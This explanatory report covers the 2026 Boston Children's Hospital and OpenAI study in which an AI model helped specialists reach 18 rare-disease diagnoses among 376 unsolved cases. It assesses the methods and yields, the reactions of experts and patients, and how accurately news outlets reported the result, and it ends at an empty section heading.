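# Reception and next steps after the Boston Children's Hospital and OpenAI rare disease diagnoses

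## What did the Boston Children's and OpenAI study do and find?

In June 2026, researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported that an AI model had helped specialists diagnose 18 of 376 rare-disease cases that earlier analysis had left unsolved. *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech et al., 2026) appeared in NEJM AI, a journal on artificial intelligence from the publishers of the New England Journal of Medicine. The researchers used a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write, to propose possible genetic causes for each case. Specialists checked the proposals, a clinical laboratory confirmed the correct ones, and the clinical team told the families.

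The team did a reanalysis, which means examining existing patients' genetic data again because knowledge about genes and diseases has grown since it was last examined. Geneticists judge a reanalysis by its diagnostic yield, the share of examined cases that end in a confirmed diagnosis, which was 4.8 percent in this study. The Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research at Boston Children's, which studies rare diseases and keeps the genetic data of thousands of families, led the clinical side.

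National news outlets covered the result within days, and the Manton Center has since started building a tool for other hospitals. How much readers can conclude from the 18 diagnoses depends on the kind of cases the team studied, what it counted as a diagnosis and what it did not measure.

### Why sequencing leaves about half of patients undiagnosed

Each rare disease affects fewer than one person in 2,000, but there are more than 7,000 of them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review of studies on AI diagnosis, reports that over 300 million people have one. About 70 to 80 percent of the diseases have a genetic cause. Patients wait an average of four to eight years for a diagnosis, and many see several specialists and have repeated tests before then.

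A person's genome has about 3 billion bases, the letters of DNA, and roughly 20,000 genes. Between 8,000 and 9,000 genes have a known link to disease, according to Alan Beggs, the Manton Center's director, in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), a recorded public discussion with three of the study's co-authors. Laboratories read DNA by sequencing it. Exome sequencing covers only the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, while genome sequencing covers nearly all of it. Software then compares the patient's DNA with a reference sequence and lists the differences, called variants, most of which are harmless.

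*Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* (Brownstein, Madden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Manton Center and its partners, reports that exome sequencing finds the cause in 25 to 58 percent of patients. Genome sequencing finds it in up to 8 percent of the remaining cases. About half of patients still have no answer, for several reasons.

One is the amount of work, because a typical test can leave hundreds of candidate variants for someone to go through. Catherine Brownstein, the scientific director of the Manton Center's gene discovery group, described how she does this by hand. She starts with the known disease genes, in case an earlier analyst missed something. If she has a "trio", meaning data from the child and both biological parents, she looks for *de novo* variants, which the child has and neither parent does. She then looks for genes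 where the child inherited one damaged copy from each parent, and after that for larger deletions and duplications. For any variant that looks interesting, she checks databases to see whether healthy people commonly carry it and whether it would harm the protein, and then reads what others have published about the gene. After several hours, she may have to reject the candidate and start on the next.

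Sometimes the data do not show the cause. Most laboratories use short-read sequencing, which breaks DNA into small fragments and pieces the sequence together from them. This method detects changes of a few bases well, but it can miss structural variants, which are deletions, insertions or rearrangements of long stretches of DNA. Brownstein and colleagues describe a 20-year-old man with a muscle disease whose exome sequencing missed a deletion of about 119,000 bases in *TTN*, a muscle gene. The deletion later turned out to be the cause of his disease.

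In other patients, the variant was already in the data, but nobody had linked its gene to a disease when the laboratory first looked, so an old negative result can later lead to a diagnosis. *Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man* (OMIM), a standard catalogue of genes and genetic diseases, adds about 250 new links between a gene and a disease every year. *Missed diagnoses*, a paper on cases that the Undiagnosed Diseases Network solved, attributes most of the cases that reanalysis resolves in clinical practice to such new links. *GREGoR* (2024), an account of a rare-disease research consortium's work, gives the same explanation and adds phenotypic expansion, the discovery that a known disease gene can cause symptoms not previously associated with it.

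But a negative result can also be an uncorrected mistake, so not every late diagnosis depends on new knowledge. *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes* reports on 553 patients whose data researchers had first analyzed in 2020. When they reanalyzed the data, they found 33 more diagnoses. Only 8 of those depended on new OMIM entries, and the other 25 came from variants that the original data processing had missed.

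Brownstein told ABC News that a genetic test that is negative now might not be negative in the future (Anthony, 2026, *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*). Rechecking a negative result means repeating hours of reading each time. Beggs said that about 5,000 families have enrolled with the Manton Center and that perhaps 2,000 of them still lack a diagnosis. Some of the data are 10 or 15 years old.

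### How a case moved through the workflow

The team used o3 Deep Research, a publicly available OpenAI system that reasons through a question and searches the literature. It is a general-purpose product and was not built for genetics. The researchers ran the cases in 2025, when o3 was the most powerful model available to them, according to NBC News Clone's *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report.

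For each case, the researchers put together a packet without names or other identifying details. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) lists the contents. Each packet described the patient's symptoms using the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary that gives every symptom, such as muscle weakness or foot drop, its own code. It also included basic facts such as age and gender, and some packets had clinicians' notes or a descriptive diagnosis. The largest item was a table of the patient's genetic variants, which showed how rare each variant is, how software predicts it will affect the protein, how ClinVar (a public database where laboratories post their judgments on variants) classifies it, and how good the sequencing signal was in each family member. Most packets included data from both biological parents.

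Analysts had already filtered that table before the model received it. Beggs explained that a genome yields perhaps 500,000 rows, one for each genetic variant, with 20 to 30 columns of information. After analysts remove the variants that are common in the population, several thousand remain, up to about 10,000, in 500 to 1,000 genes. Suyash Shringarpure, a statistical geneticist at OpenAI and a co-author, said the team put a lot of effort into curating the data and that he did not recall testing any other model. So the study cannot show how much of the result came from the model's reasoning rather than from well-prepared data.

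The prompt asked for the most plausible molecular explanation of the patient's condition and the evidence for it. Beggs and Brownstein helped write it. They reviewed the model's early answers and added warnings against recurring mistakes. One warning concerned sequencing depth, the number of times the machine has read a given position. When depth is low, an apparent variant may be an error, and the model, like human analysts, had been treating some of these as real.

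The model then wrote a report that combined the symptoms, the inheritance pattern, the variant and the published research into an argument. Older software for this task often returns a ranked list of genes, but the team wanted an explanation that a reviewer could examine critically. According to Beggs, a report usually named two to six possible variants, and sometimes none was right.

At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. They applied the ACMG/AMP criteria, which clinical laboratories use to grade variants. The five grades are benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing). Interesting variants often stay at uncertain significance because there is too little evidence to move them either way.

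Jaech and colleagues defined what would count as a diagnosis before they began. The variant had to reach one of the top two grades, a CLIA-certified laboratory (a US laboratory that meets the federal standard for tests used in patient care) had to confirm it, and the family had to receive the result. The count of 18 diagnoses is more reliable because this strict standard excluded suggestions from the model that merely looked right to a researcher.

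### How the model did on cases with known answers

Before analyzing the unsolved cases, the researchers tested the workflow on patients whose diagnoses they already knew. They ran cases twice, since a language model can give different answers to the same question, and counted a case as a success when both runs were correct. In a mixed set of rare conditions, the model found the right gene and variant in 48 of 51 cases (94 percent). In a set of neuromuscular cases, it gave the right diagnosis in 45 of 57 (79 percent).

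Another set consisted of 15 patients with long-read genomes. Long-read sequencing uses much longer fragments of DNA and shows large or complex changes more clearly. The model named the right gene in all 15 cases, and in 12 it also identified both disease-causing alleles (the patient's two copies of the gene). In recessive diseases both copies must be faulty, so identifying only one makes the gene a likely cause but leaves the diagnosis incomplete.

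These scores probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. The researchers used the solved cases to improve the prompt, and Shringarpure recalled watching the share of correct answers climb to 80 or 90 percent as they did so. A fair test would use cases that had played no part in the tuning. Solved cases may also be easier, since a variant that has already explained someone's disease is more likely to be labeled "pathogenic" in ClinVar, and the packet included that label. The tests do establish that the output was good enough to be worth an expert's time, which is how Shringarpure described their purpose. The model's own confidence scores were also higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and Brownstein says that in a group of 20 solved cases, the only apparent error pointed to something the clinicians had overlooked.

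### The 376 unsolved cases

The unsolved cases came from four groups of patients. The ranges in the last column are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone could have moved each percentage.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Diagnostic yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9 to 17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8 to 16.0% |
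| Sudden unexpected death in pediatrics | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1 to 3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7 to 40.5% |
| Total | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9 to 7.5% |

The overall figure combines groups with very different yields. More than half of the cases were children who had died suddenly. Boston Children's Hospital's *Gene panel helps investigate sudden unexpected death in children* describes these as deaths that neither a traditional autopsy nor an investigation of the scene can explain. Many may have no single-gene cause, and when a child seemed well until the day of death, there are few symptoms to match against a gene. Without this group, the yield is 16 of 176, or about 9 percent. The early psychosis group has the highest yield in the table, but that figure is the least informative because it is based on two patients out of 15.

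It is harder to say how thoroughly others had searched these cases before. OpenAI writes that many had gone through several commercial or institutional analysis systems and that teams from several specialties had discussed them. Brownstein also stressed how often people had analyzed them. Beggs's account in the public discussion was somewhat different. He said the center had looked at many of the cases years ago, with the knowledge of the time, and had not had a chance to go back. Both accounts can be true of a collection this size. But a case that three teams reviewed last year is a much harder test than one untouched since 2014, and a single yield for both kinds of case does not show how many diagnoses came from each.

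Some of the diagnoses were easy once someone looked. Brownstein said the answer was sometimes a known pathogenic variant in a gene that had been linked to the symptoms only after the case first arrived, and she called these a "no-brainer". In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

Other diagnoses took more interpretation. One patient, Kyra, was nine when her mother noticed that she could no longer get as low in her karate stances. By 13 she was using a wheelchair and depended on a ventilator. The reanalysis led the team to a frameshift variant in the gene *HSPB8*, in which added or missing bases garble the rest of the gene's instructions. The team diagnosed a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a disease in which abnormal protein structures build up in muscle fibers, and a genetic counselor called her about a week before her 28th birthday.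 Her variant did not perfectly fit the best-known disorder of *HSPB8*, so the case may widen what doctors expect the gene to do, but settling that will take more patients and laboratory work.

The prompt asked for a single-gene cause, but the model sometimes produced more than that. In one case it identified variants in two genes, *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*, which together helped explain a patient's muscle and neurodevelopmental problems. In another it suggested that *TTN* and a second gene, *SRPK3*, were acting jointly. It also produced a research lead on the skin condition vitiligo, which is not among the 18 diagnoses.

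### A deletion that was not in the table

The most striking case came from the early psychosis group. The patient had heart, immune, neurodevelopmental and psychiatric problems, and nothing in the variant table explained all of them.

The table contained a run of low-quality calls on chromosome 22. A call is the software's determination of which bases a person has at a given position, and its quality score shows how well the sequencing data support it. A single low-quality call looks like noise, and the prompt had included a warning about poorly supported variants. But a run of them can occur because one of the person's two copies of the chromosome is missing a stretch of DNA. The sequencer then collects only about half the usual number of fragments from that stretch, which leaves the software with less data for each call.

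The model connected this run with the patient's symptoms and proposed a 22q11.2 deletion, which is the loss of a segment at band 11.2 on the long arm (q) of chromosome 22. This loss can cause DiGeorge syndrome, which can include heart defects, weak immunity, delayed development and psychiatric illness. No row in the table listed the deletion, but the team ordered follow-up genome sequencing, which confirmed it.

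This is good evidence that the model did more in this case than look up labels, since there was no label to look up. It had to treat the quality scores as information about the chromosome and match the result to a syndrome. The diagnosis is less impressive as a test of medical knowledge, because the 22q11.2 deletion is among the best-known conditions in genetics and routine chromosome tests can detect it. One success also can't show how often the model finds such deletions, and because the researchers did not check systematically for structural variants, nobody knows how many others it missed.

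### Seven of the 18 were rediscoveries

In seven of the 18 cases, another institution or laboratory had already made the diagnosis, but the record that the research team reviewed did not contain it. Jaech and colleagues call these cases rediscoveries, and they therefore use the phrase "new local diagnoses" in the paper's abstract. A family may visit several hospitals and send samples to several laboratories, whose databases use different identifiers and formats, so a result in one place does not automatically reach the others.

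The rediscoveries are useful for judging the model because they work as a small blind test: the model and the reviewers reached an answer that other experts had reached separately. They are less useful for measuring the benefit to patients, since some of those families may already have known the diagnosis. Without them, 11 diagnoses remain, or 2.9 percent of the 376 cases.

Brownstein defended the value of these diagnoses to NBC News. She said that if a new treatment appears, the center can find the right patients immediately, but only if its own records are complete. That is a real benefit, though better record-sharing between hospitals would also provide it without AI.

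### What the researchers did not measure

In its account of the study, OpenAI is open about the gaps. The researchers did not measure time saved, cost, clinicians' effort, the work that false positives created, or changes in patients' care. The study was retrospective (it looked back at existing cases), and the four groups differed greatly. The reviewers could see the model's confidence scores while they judged its suggestions, which may have swayed them. Nobody gave the same 376 cases to human analysts or cheaper software as a comparison, to see how many of the 18 they would have found.

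The missing figure on false positives may be the most important for a hospital that wants to copy the method. If Beggs's estimate of two to six candidates per case held across all 376 cases, the model put forward roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or about 40 to 125 for every confirmed diagnosis. At least two people had to review each one, though many would have been quick to dismiss. The researchers told ABC News that the AI helped them sift through a case in about six to 10 minutes, but without the hours of expert review that followed, that number is little help in judging whether the method saves work overall.

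As with structural variants, the researchers did not systematically assess repeat expansions, in which a short piece of DNA recurs too many times; deep-intronic changes, which lie in the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out before making a protein; or mosaicism, where only some of a person's cells carry the variant. These kinds of genetic change may explain some of the 358 cases without a new diagnosis, but a filtered table of short-read variants would often not include them.

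### Who did the work, and who paid

The lead author is Aaron Jaech. Brownstein and Beggs both hold posts at Boston Children's and Harvard Medical School, and Shringarpure is on OpenAI's technical staff. The abstract lists the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development and unnamed others as funders, and OpenAI says it helped support the study. The OpenAI Foundation, a separate body, is paying for the next stage.

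OpenAI made the model, had at least one employee among the authors and wrote the most detailed public summary of the results. That is a reason for care with claims about how hard the cases were or how promising the approach looks. It is less of a worry for the count of diagnoses, which depends on two questions with outside standards, whether a variant meets the ACMG/AMP criteria and whether a certified laboratory can find it in the patient's DNA.

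OpenAI published a larger figure three weeks before the paper came out. *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), a customer story about the hospital's use of ChatGPT, credits AI with more than 40 diagnoses of rare conditions that had previously gone unresolved. It attributes them to a "co-pilot geneticist" that the hospital developed, and it quotes the hospital's chief innovation officer, John Brownstein. The story does not give the number of cases the hospital examined, the standard it used for a diagnosis or the share of rediscoveries, so readers cannot calculate a yield from it. Some or all of the 18 diagnoses may be among the 40, so adding the two figures could count the same patients twice.

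## How did clinicians, rare-disease specialists and patients respond?

Most of the public praise for the study came from the researchers, the hospital, OpenAI, and patients of the Manton Center, all of whom have a stake in it. Few outsiders have commented on the study itself. NBC News quoted two experts who had no part in it, Finlayson and Rehm wrote a commentary on what it means for clinical genetics, and the coordinator of a health-information forum complained about a newspaper's coverage. The experts were favorable, but they are too few to represent clinical geneticists in general.

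### The research team

Catherine Brownstein was the most enthusiastic. "It's a total game changer," she said in the report that NBC News Clone reproduces. She conceded that finding new diagnoses in almost 5 percent of cases "doesn't sound like a lot", but called the number huge given how many times people had already analyzed these genomes.

An earlier interview helps explain why 5 percent looks large to her. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Gene Hunting with o1-pro*, a podcast episode about her use of an older OpenAI model, she recalled that few patients could get sequencing when she started in 2011. An exome cost close to $4,000, so doctors reserved it for patients who almost certainly had a genetic disease, and the team diagnosed about 80 percent of them. The same test now costs about $160. Other hospitals and companies solve the easier cases, the Manton Center receives the ones they couldn't,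 and its diagnosis rate has fallen to about 10 percent. By comparison, nearly 5 percent from cases the center already had on file is respectable. But the comparison is loose, because the 18 diagnoses include seven rediscoveries and, by Beggs's account, the center had not looked at many of the cases for years.

The podcast also shows that Brownstein had ties to OpenAI and high expectations of the technology before she gave her verdict in June 2026. The company had given her a grant for ChatGPT Pro, which cost subscribers $200 a month, and the host said she was helping it develop uses for its models. In a clip at the start of the episode, she predicted "a huge game changer and time saver" for geneticists.

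Spichak (2026) reports in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* that she was skeptical of this particular system at first, and that the model seemed to falter on the early test cases. She changed her mind when it did well on the solved cases, and she was "speechless" at its research lead on vitiligo, a disease in which the immune system attacks the skin's pigment cells.

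That lead came from one of the center's oldest cases, roughly number 151 of about 3,100. The patient had vitiligo, high blood pressure in the lungs and a heart defect, and the model proposed the gene *S1PR1*. At OpenAI's public discussion, Brownstein said her first reaction was "What? No." Then she saw that the model had found a paper from about 2000 linking the gene to vitiligo, and had pieced together a biological pathway from several other papers. She said people searching the literature get tired around the fourth page of results, while the model's search had gone on to the thirtieth. The scientist who cloned the gene in 1988 works in the next building, and Brownstein's team is now investigating the link. The lead explains her enthusiasm better than the percentage does, but it remains a hypothesis until experiments test it.

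Alan Beggs talked more about the limits of memory, saying in OpenAI's account of the study that he and Brownstein "can't possibly keep 8,000 different diseases in our heads". Each knows a different small set of genes well, while the model has information about all of them. This is a good argument for using a computer, but it also applies to older gene-ranking software, which draws on databases of thousands of diseases. The argument for a language model in particular depends more on the ability Brownstein described to read scattered papers and connect them.

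Beggs also expects the model to make diagnosis much faster, but he said he was "not at all worried about losing my job" because someone still has to interpret the findings and decide what to do next. Brownstein told ABC News's Anthony that "a human has to review everything that the AI does." Spichak writes that this review is needed because errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are common with any LLM.

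At OpenAI's event, Brownstein described the reception as positive and asked, "how can you argue with this?" Her point, that nobody could be upset about diagnosing children, is true, but it leaves open how many of these children a specialist with ordinary software and a few free hours would also have diagnosed.

### The hospital's management and OpenAI

John Brownstein, Boston Children's chief innovation officer, said the obstacle in these cases was the limit of what people can take in, not a lack of effort, according to TechBriefly (2026). He credited the combination of genetic data, symptoms, literature search and AI reasoning. The hospital is OpenAI's enterprise client as well as its research partner, and OpenAI's customer story about it has a "Contact sales" link under the headline. More than a third of the hospital's employees use AI tools every day, so Brownstein was also speaking for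 a program much larger than this study.

OpenAI's staff sounded more careful than some of the researchers. "We definitely don't want to overhype this," Ashley Alexander, the company's head of health, told NBC News. She added that people should not miss what is possible with "the version of ChatGPT that's in their pocket today."

Those two remarks are hard to reconcile. The result depended on carefully prepared data and a prompt that two geneticists had helped to write, which ordinary users do not have. OpenAI's written account is more cautious than Alexander's second remark. In it, the company warns that the research is not evidence that patients, clinicians or customers should use its models to diagnose disease, and calls the yield "modest but meaningful".

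Suyash Shringarpure, an OpenAI geneticist and co-author, attributed the missed diagnoses to a lack of time. A researcher can spend only so long on one case, he explained, and the paper that explains it may come out a year later. At the OpenAI event, he said that 95 percent of the cases remain unsolved and that he hoped specialists could spend more time on them.

### Experts with no part in the study

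Adam Rodman, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who specializes in the use of AI in medicine, called a yield of 5 percent "truly meaningful" in a written comment to NBC News. He said the method could be a screening tool to speed up work on large backlogs of old cases.

The method could produce many diagnoses at a single hospital, which may be what Rodman has in mind. Perhaps 2,000 families at the Manton Center still lack a diagnosis. If the study's rate held for all of them, the method would produce about 96 diagnoses, or nearly 60 excluding rediscoveries. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the study's yield ranged from 1 to 13 percent across patient groups. A screening tool also has to save experts more work than it creates, and the researchers did not measure how much work false leads caused. Rodman's comment is best read as a reason to test the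 method on a backlog.

Chunhua Weng, a professor of bioinformatics at Columbia University, called the paper a "wonderful" contribution to the field but was concerned about trustworthiness and said that people must rigorously review what an LLM produces. The paper says the same. Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country told Spichak that AI errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases, where the evidence is thin. Her own research suggests that doctors sometimes trust an AI's judgment even when new clinical information contradicts it. She was speaking about AI in diagnosis generally and did not identify a mistake in the Boston cases.

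The longest outside response seems to be Finlayson and Rehm's commentary, *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory* (2026), which is summarized in a newsletter from the US National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC). Finlayson and Rehm expect more patients to reanalyze their own genomes with consumer AI, whatever the developers recommend. They propose rules for privacy and data sharing, and they want accredited professionals to interpret the findings before they affect a patient's care. Unlike Weng, who was thinking of the specialist reviewing a model's output, they are concerned with patients who arrive with results that no specialist has seen.

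The newsletter's summary also says that the AI platform found its diagnoses "with minimal expert input". This is misleading about the project as a whole, because experts prepared the data, corrected the prompt and reviewed every candidate. The phrase may be fair if it refers only to the minutes when the model was running.

Genetic counselors have a stake in this because they often explain results to families. The newsletter's editors welcome AI's help with unsolved cases, but they ask whether the profession risks "outsourcing the very critical thinking skills" that let counselors challenge assumptions and speak up for patients. They also ask whether these systems work equally well across languages and populations. A subcommittee on AI produces the newsletter, and the editors' questions are about AI in genetics generally, so they are not the society's official position on the Boston study.

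The sharpest criticism came from Neil Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates Healthcare Information For All, a forum with 20,000 members in 180 countries. In a post about an article in the British newspaper *The Independent*, Pakenham-Walsh (2026) called himself "a strong supporter of AI" and said it was probably saving many lives already. The next day, after Najeeb (2026), a forum member in Jordan, asked for the full citation, Pakenham-Walsh looked up the paper's abstract and wrote that the newspaper had "hyped" the study. He objected that it had reported the 18 diagnoses without saying that 376 cases were studied, and said that 18 out of 376 was less impressive than 18 out of 18.

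He was right that readers need both numbers. But 18 out of 18 was never a realistic standard for these patients, because earlier analysis had failed in all 376 cases and some may have no single-gene cause to find. He criticized the reporting and did not dispute any of the diagnoses or how the researchers reached them.

Patient organizations have been less visible. The National Organization for Rare Disorders (2026), a US group known as NORD, does not appear to have commented on the study, though it is open to using AI. In March 2026, three months before the paper came out, it announced a partnership with the company OpenEvidence to produce summaries of rare diseases, in which AI condenses the medical literature and specialists review the text.

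Researchers elsewhere had begun testing LLMs on undiagnosed patients before the Boston paper appeared. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2025) described a study that compared LLMs with earlier clinical review for patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US program for people whom other doctors could not diagnose. Cathy Shyr, the study's first author, said that the models had done well on cases prepared by experts but that few researchers had examined whether they could help with rare diseases. The Boston result is an early answer to that question, which may partly explain why outside experts welcomed a yield of 5 percent.

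### Kyra Benton

Kyra Benton, one of the 18 patients diagnosed, is the only one whose own account appears in the coverage by NBC, ABC and OpenAI. She has myofibrillar myopathy. When she was nine, she was having difficulty in karate, had begun to walk on her toes, struggled to run normally and was slowing down at soccer practice. Her pediatrician could not explain the weakness and referred her to a specialist. According to NBC News Clone, an expert in neuromuscular disease in New York could not identify her condition, and neither could Boston Children's after her health had worsened for several years.

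She developed severe heart problems, and at 13 she had a tracheotomy, an operation to make an opening in the windpipe. Her condition later stopped getting worse, but she still had no explanation for it and came to terms with never having one.

The Manton Center called in the summer of 2025. Benton remembers the caller saying they knew it had been about 15 years but they had some news. "I just didn't expect to get an answer in my lifetime," she told Anthony, and she thought her family had not expected one either.

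The diagnosis did not bring a treatment, because the disease has no cure. She also learned little about her future, because her form of the disease is so rare that doctors know little about its long-term course, according to OpenAI's account. She describes "clarity and closure" and a connection to other people who have the condition. "At the very least it's nice to have a name," she said. Only 60 cases have been published, according to the charity CureMFM13, which ABC cites in its report.

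Benton was surprised to hear that AI had played a part, and she told NBC News that she is generally not much in favor of it. She made an exception for her own case, where she thought it had led to the kind of breakthrough that can change people's lives. She told Anthony that AI can be very useful for assisting researchers with cases as complicated as hers, but "we do have to be very cautious." She added that when a health problem changes your life, you want a "human touch" and to feel that people listen to you and see more than a condition.

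Her view is close to how the project worked, with specialists checking the result and a genetic counselor making the call. It doesn't necessarily represent everyone in the study, and the coverage includes nothing from the families of the two children whose sudden deaths the team explained, or from any of the 358 patients and families whose search again ended without an answer.

### What other patients gained from a name

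Specialists describe similar benefits from diagnoses made outside this study. Brownstein told The Cognitive Revolution about a bone disorder that ran through three generations of one family. The oldest patient was in his nineties when he learned its cause, and had already had unnecessary operations. The diagnosis let him explain his condition in 10 seconds instead of listing symptoms for three minutes.

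For younger patients, a diagnosis can have more practical effects. Spichak reports on Antony, a boy in Canada who was diagnosed with Chung-Jansen syndrome at age 10. ThinkRare, a program that searches hospital records for children who may need genetic testing, had flagged his case. Alexandre White-Brown, a genetic counselor who manages the program, said the biggest change for the family was access to help at school that they could not get before. Testing also showed that Antony's mother and brothers had the same condition.

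Stav Rones, a research participant at the Manton Center, gave the fullest account of such effects at the OpenAI event. He grew up near Boston, where he rowed and played baseball and basketball. As a teenager he began to have pain and trouble with certain movements that other young athletes did not have. It took three to four years to establish that the problem was neurological, and at least five more to establish that it was genetic. During that time he also received a wrong diagnosis.

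Rones, now a software engineer in Miami, said he could have been doing things that made his condition worse before he knew what it was. Through the diagnosis, he also met other people with the same disease. One of the biggest changes was in family planning, because he learned what the condition could mean for his future children and how modern technology could help. Beggs added that Rones had been able to contact a company developing a drug specifically for his condition.

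That is more than Benton's diagnosis has given her so far, and Beggs acknowledged that only a small subset of patients today get a specific therapy from a genetic diagnosis. Rones's story does not show what AI contributed. He spoke at an event OpenAI organized to present the study, but nobody there said he was one of the 18 or that a model had helped find his diagnosis.

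## How did news outlets report the results, and how accurately?

NBC News and ABC News did most of the original reporting, and both presented the AI as helping specialists, not replacing them. Most other outlets rewrote NBC's report or OpenAI's announcement and left out some of the qualifications. Their most common mistake was to treat all 18 diagnoses as new, although other institutions had already made seven of them. The most misleading omission was in ABC's article, which never mentions that the team studied 376 cases.

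### Who interviewed people and who rewrote

NBC published its report on June 18, 2026, the day the paper came out. It quoted Kyra Benton and Catherine Brownstein, as well as OpenAI's head of health and two experts from outside the study. The outside experts had probably seen the paper in advance, since journals often give reporters early copies to collect comments.

ABC followed with a video interview, Good Morning America's *Using AI to help diagnose rare genetic diseases* (2026), dated June 19. The caption calls Brownstein "an assistant at Harvard Medical School", probably a shortened academic title. Anthony's article appeared on the ABC News and Good Morning America websites on June 20. Anthony, a psychiatry resident and member of ABC's medical unit, interviewed Benton and Brownstein but quoted nobody from outside the study.

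iHeartRadio's *Doctors Used AI To Diagnose 18 Kids With Rare Diseases* (2026) is a rewrite of NBC's report, which it links to, and came out the same day. The company's stations, including WRKO in Boston and KOGO in San Diego, ran identical text and filed it under both "national news" and "weird news". The page also has the keyword "ai-assisted", which may describe the study or how iHeart produced the article.

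The iHeart article combines NBC's report on the study with OpenAI's May 29 customer story, which is about the hospital's use of AI in general. The quotations from Benton and the outside experts come from NBC, while the claims of more than 40 diagnoses and 60,000 hours saved come from OpenAI. Most of those hours were saved by automating office work such as handling invoices, but readers could easily take them for a result of the genetic research.

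In Britain, The Independent published a long article and a five-bullet summary, *AI solves 18 medical mysteries in ‘total game changer’ for patients* (2026). The summary includes no interviews of its own. People magazine's headline used the same "game changer" quotation.

The trade press worked mainly from OpenAI's announcement. TechInformed mentions that OpenAI had summarized the paper. Clinical Lab Products credits "a release" for its Brownstein quotation about time being the bottleneck, which also appears on OpenAI's page. *Harvard and Boston Children’s use AI to revisit unsolved genetic cases* (Çelebi, 2026) and TechBriefly's article begin with nearly the same sentence. The next substantial reporting came on August 27, when Spichak published new interviews with Brownstein and an outside researcher.

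The number of headlines makes the coverage look broader than it was. PULSE, a website that measures how fast news stories spread, listed 11 items about the study. One was OpenAI's own announcement, and two were the same article on ABC's two websites. That leaves nine outlets, and only NBC and ABC are known to have interviewed anyone. On another page, PULSE counted The Independent and Yahoo News Canada as two independent sources, although their headlines were identical.

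The table compares the five accounts that reached general readers or added reporting of their own.

| Account | New interviews | Gives the share of cases diagnosed | Mentions the rediscoveries | Description of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Yes | Yes | Yes | The most powerful one available to the team in 2025 |
| Anthony, ABC News | Yes | No | No | "Newly developed" |
| iHeartRadio | No | Yes | No | OpenAI's o3 |
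| The Independent, summary | No | Yes | No | o3, released in April 2025 |
| Spichak | Yes | Yes | No | "Developed using" o3 Deep Research |

### Did the AI diagnose anyone?

OpenAI said in its announcement, "The model did not diagnose any patient or make any clinical decision." Physicians did both, working from the model's suggestions.

NBC's headline that AI "helped diagnose" the children is a fair summary. TechInformed was more exact, writing that the workflow surfaced leads that were later confirmed as diagnoses. Harvard Medical School's *AI Model Could Help With Difficult Pediatric Genetic Diagnosis*, which introduces a short video, calls the model an "evidence-sifting assistant". Harvard took part in the study and so had an interest in praising it, but its wording was more careful than most newspaper headlines.

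Other headlines credited only the software. The Independent ran "AI solves 18 medical mysteries", and the technology site Tech Times ran "OpenAI o3 Solves 18 Cases Specialists Could Not". The newsletter The Neuron also misstated the result in its headline, "OpenAI found 18 rare diseases", because the team diagnosed 18 patients and did not discover 18 diseases.

The error grew as websites summarized one another. *OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital AI cracks cases of rare diseases*, on the aggregator Feedbagel, says a new model "successfully diagnosed" 18 patients. PULSE used almost the same words at the top of its page, although in the summary a few lines down, it says the AI helped with diagnoses. PULSE generates these summaries automatically from headlines and labels this one "fact-checked", with 83 percent of the claims supported.

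The model also proposed causes in many of the 358 cases that did not end in a diagnosis, so specialists had to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Readers who learn only that AI diagnosed 18 children would not know about the wrong suggestions or the specialists' role in rejecting them.

### Were all 18 diagnoses new?

Seven of the 18 diagnoses were rediscoveries, but Çelebi and TechBriefly both wrote of "18 new diagnoses", and iHeart and The Independent also called the diagnoses new. NBC reported the rediscoveries and gave Brownstein's explanation of why they still mattered. Anthony, Spichak, iHeart and The Independent's summary did not mention them.

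The researchers are partly to blame because they wrote "new local diagnoses" in the paper's abstract. A reporter in a hurry could easily drop "local" without realizing that nearly 40 percent of the diagnoses were not new in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI plainly explained the seven rediscoveries in its announcement, so the outlets that rewrote it had the information.

Boston Children's Hospital has less excuse for its error. Its Manton Center page describes 18 diagnoses "that had previously gone unrecognized", but someone elsewhere had already recognized the disease in seven of the patients.

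The rediscoveries also weaken the popular claim that these cases had "stumped" doctors. The claim is accurate for Benton, since specialists in New York and Boston had failed to identify the disease, but not for a patient whom another hospital had already diagnosed. It also overstates what the software achieved in the cases that Brownstein called a "no-brainer".

In *AI tools help diagnose 18 children with previously undiagnosed rare diseases*, Sacks drew a useful distinction between the "questionable health advice" of online chatbots and the same tools in doctors' hands. But Sacks also wrote that the tools had been proven to accomplish "what doctors can't on their own", which the study did not show. Doctors elsewhere had reached seven of the diagnoses on their own, and the study had no comparison group for the rest.

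### The missing 376

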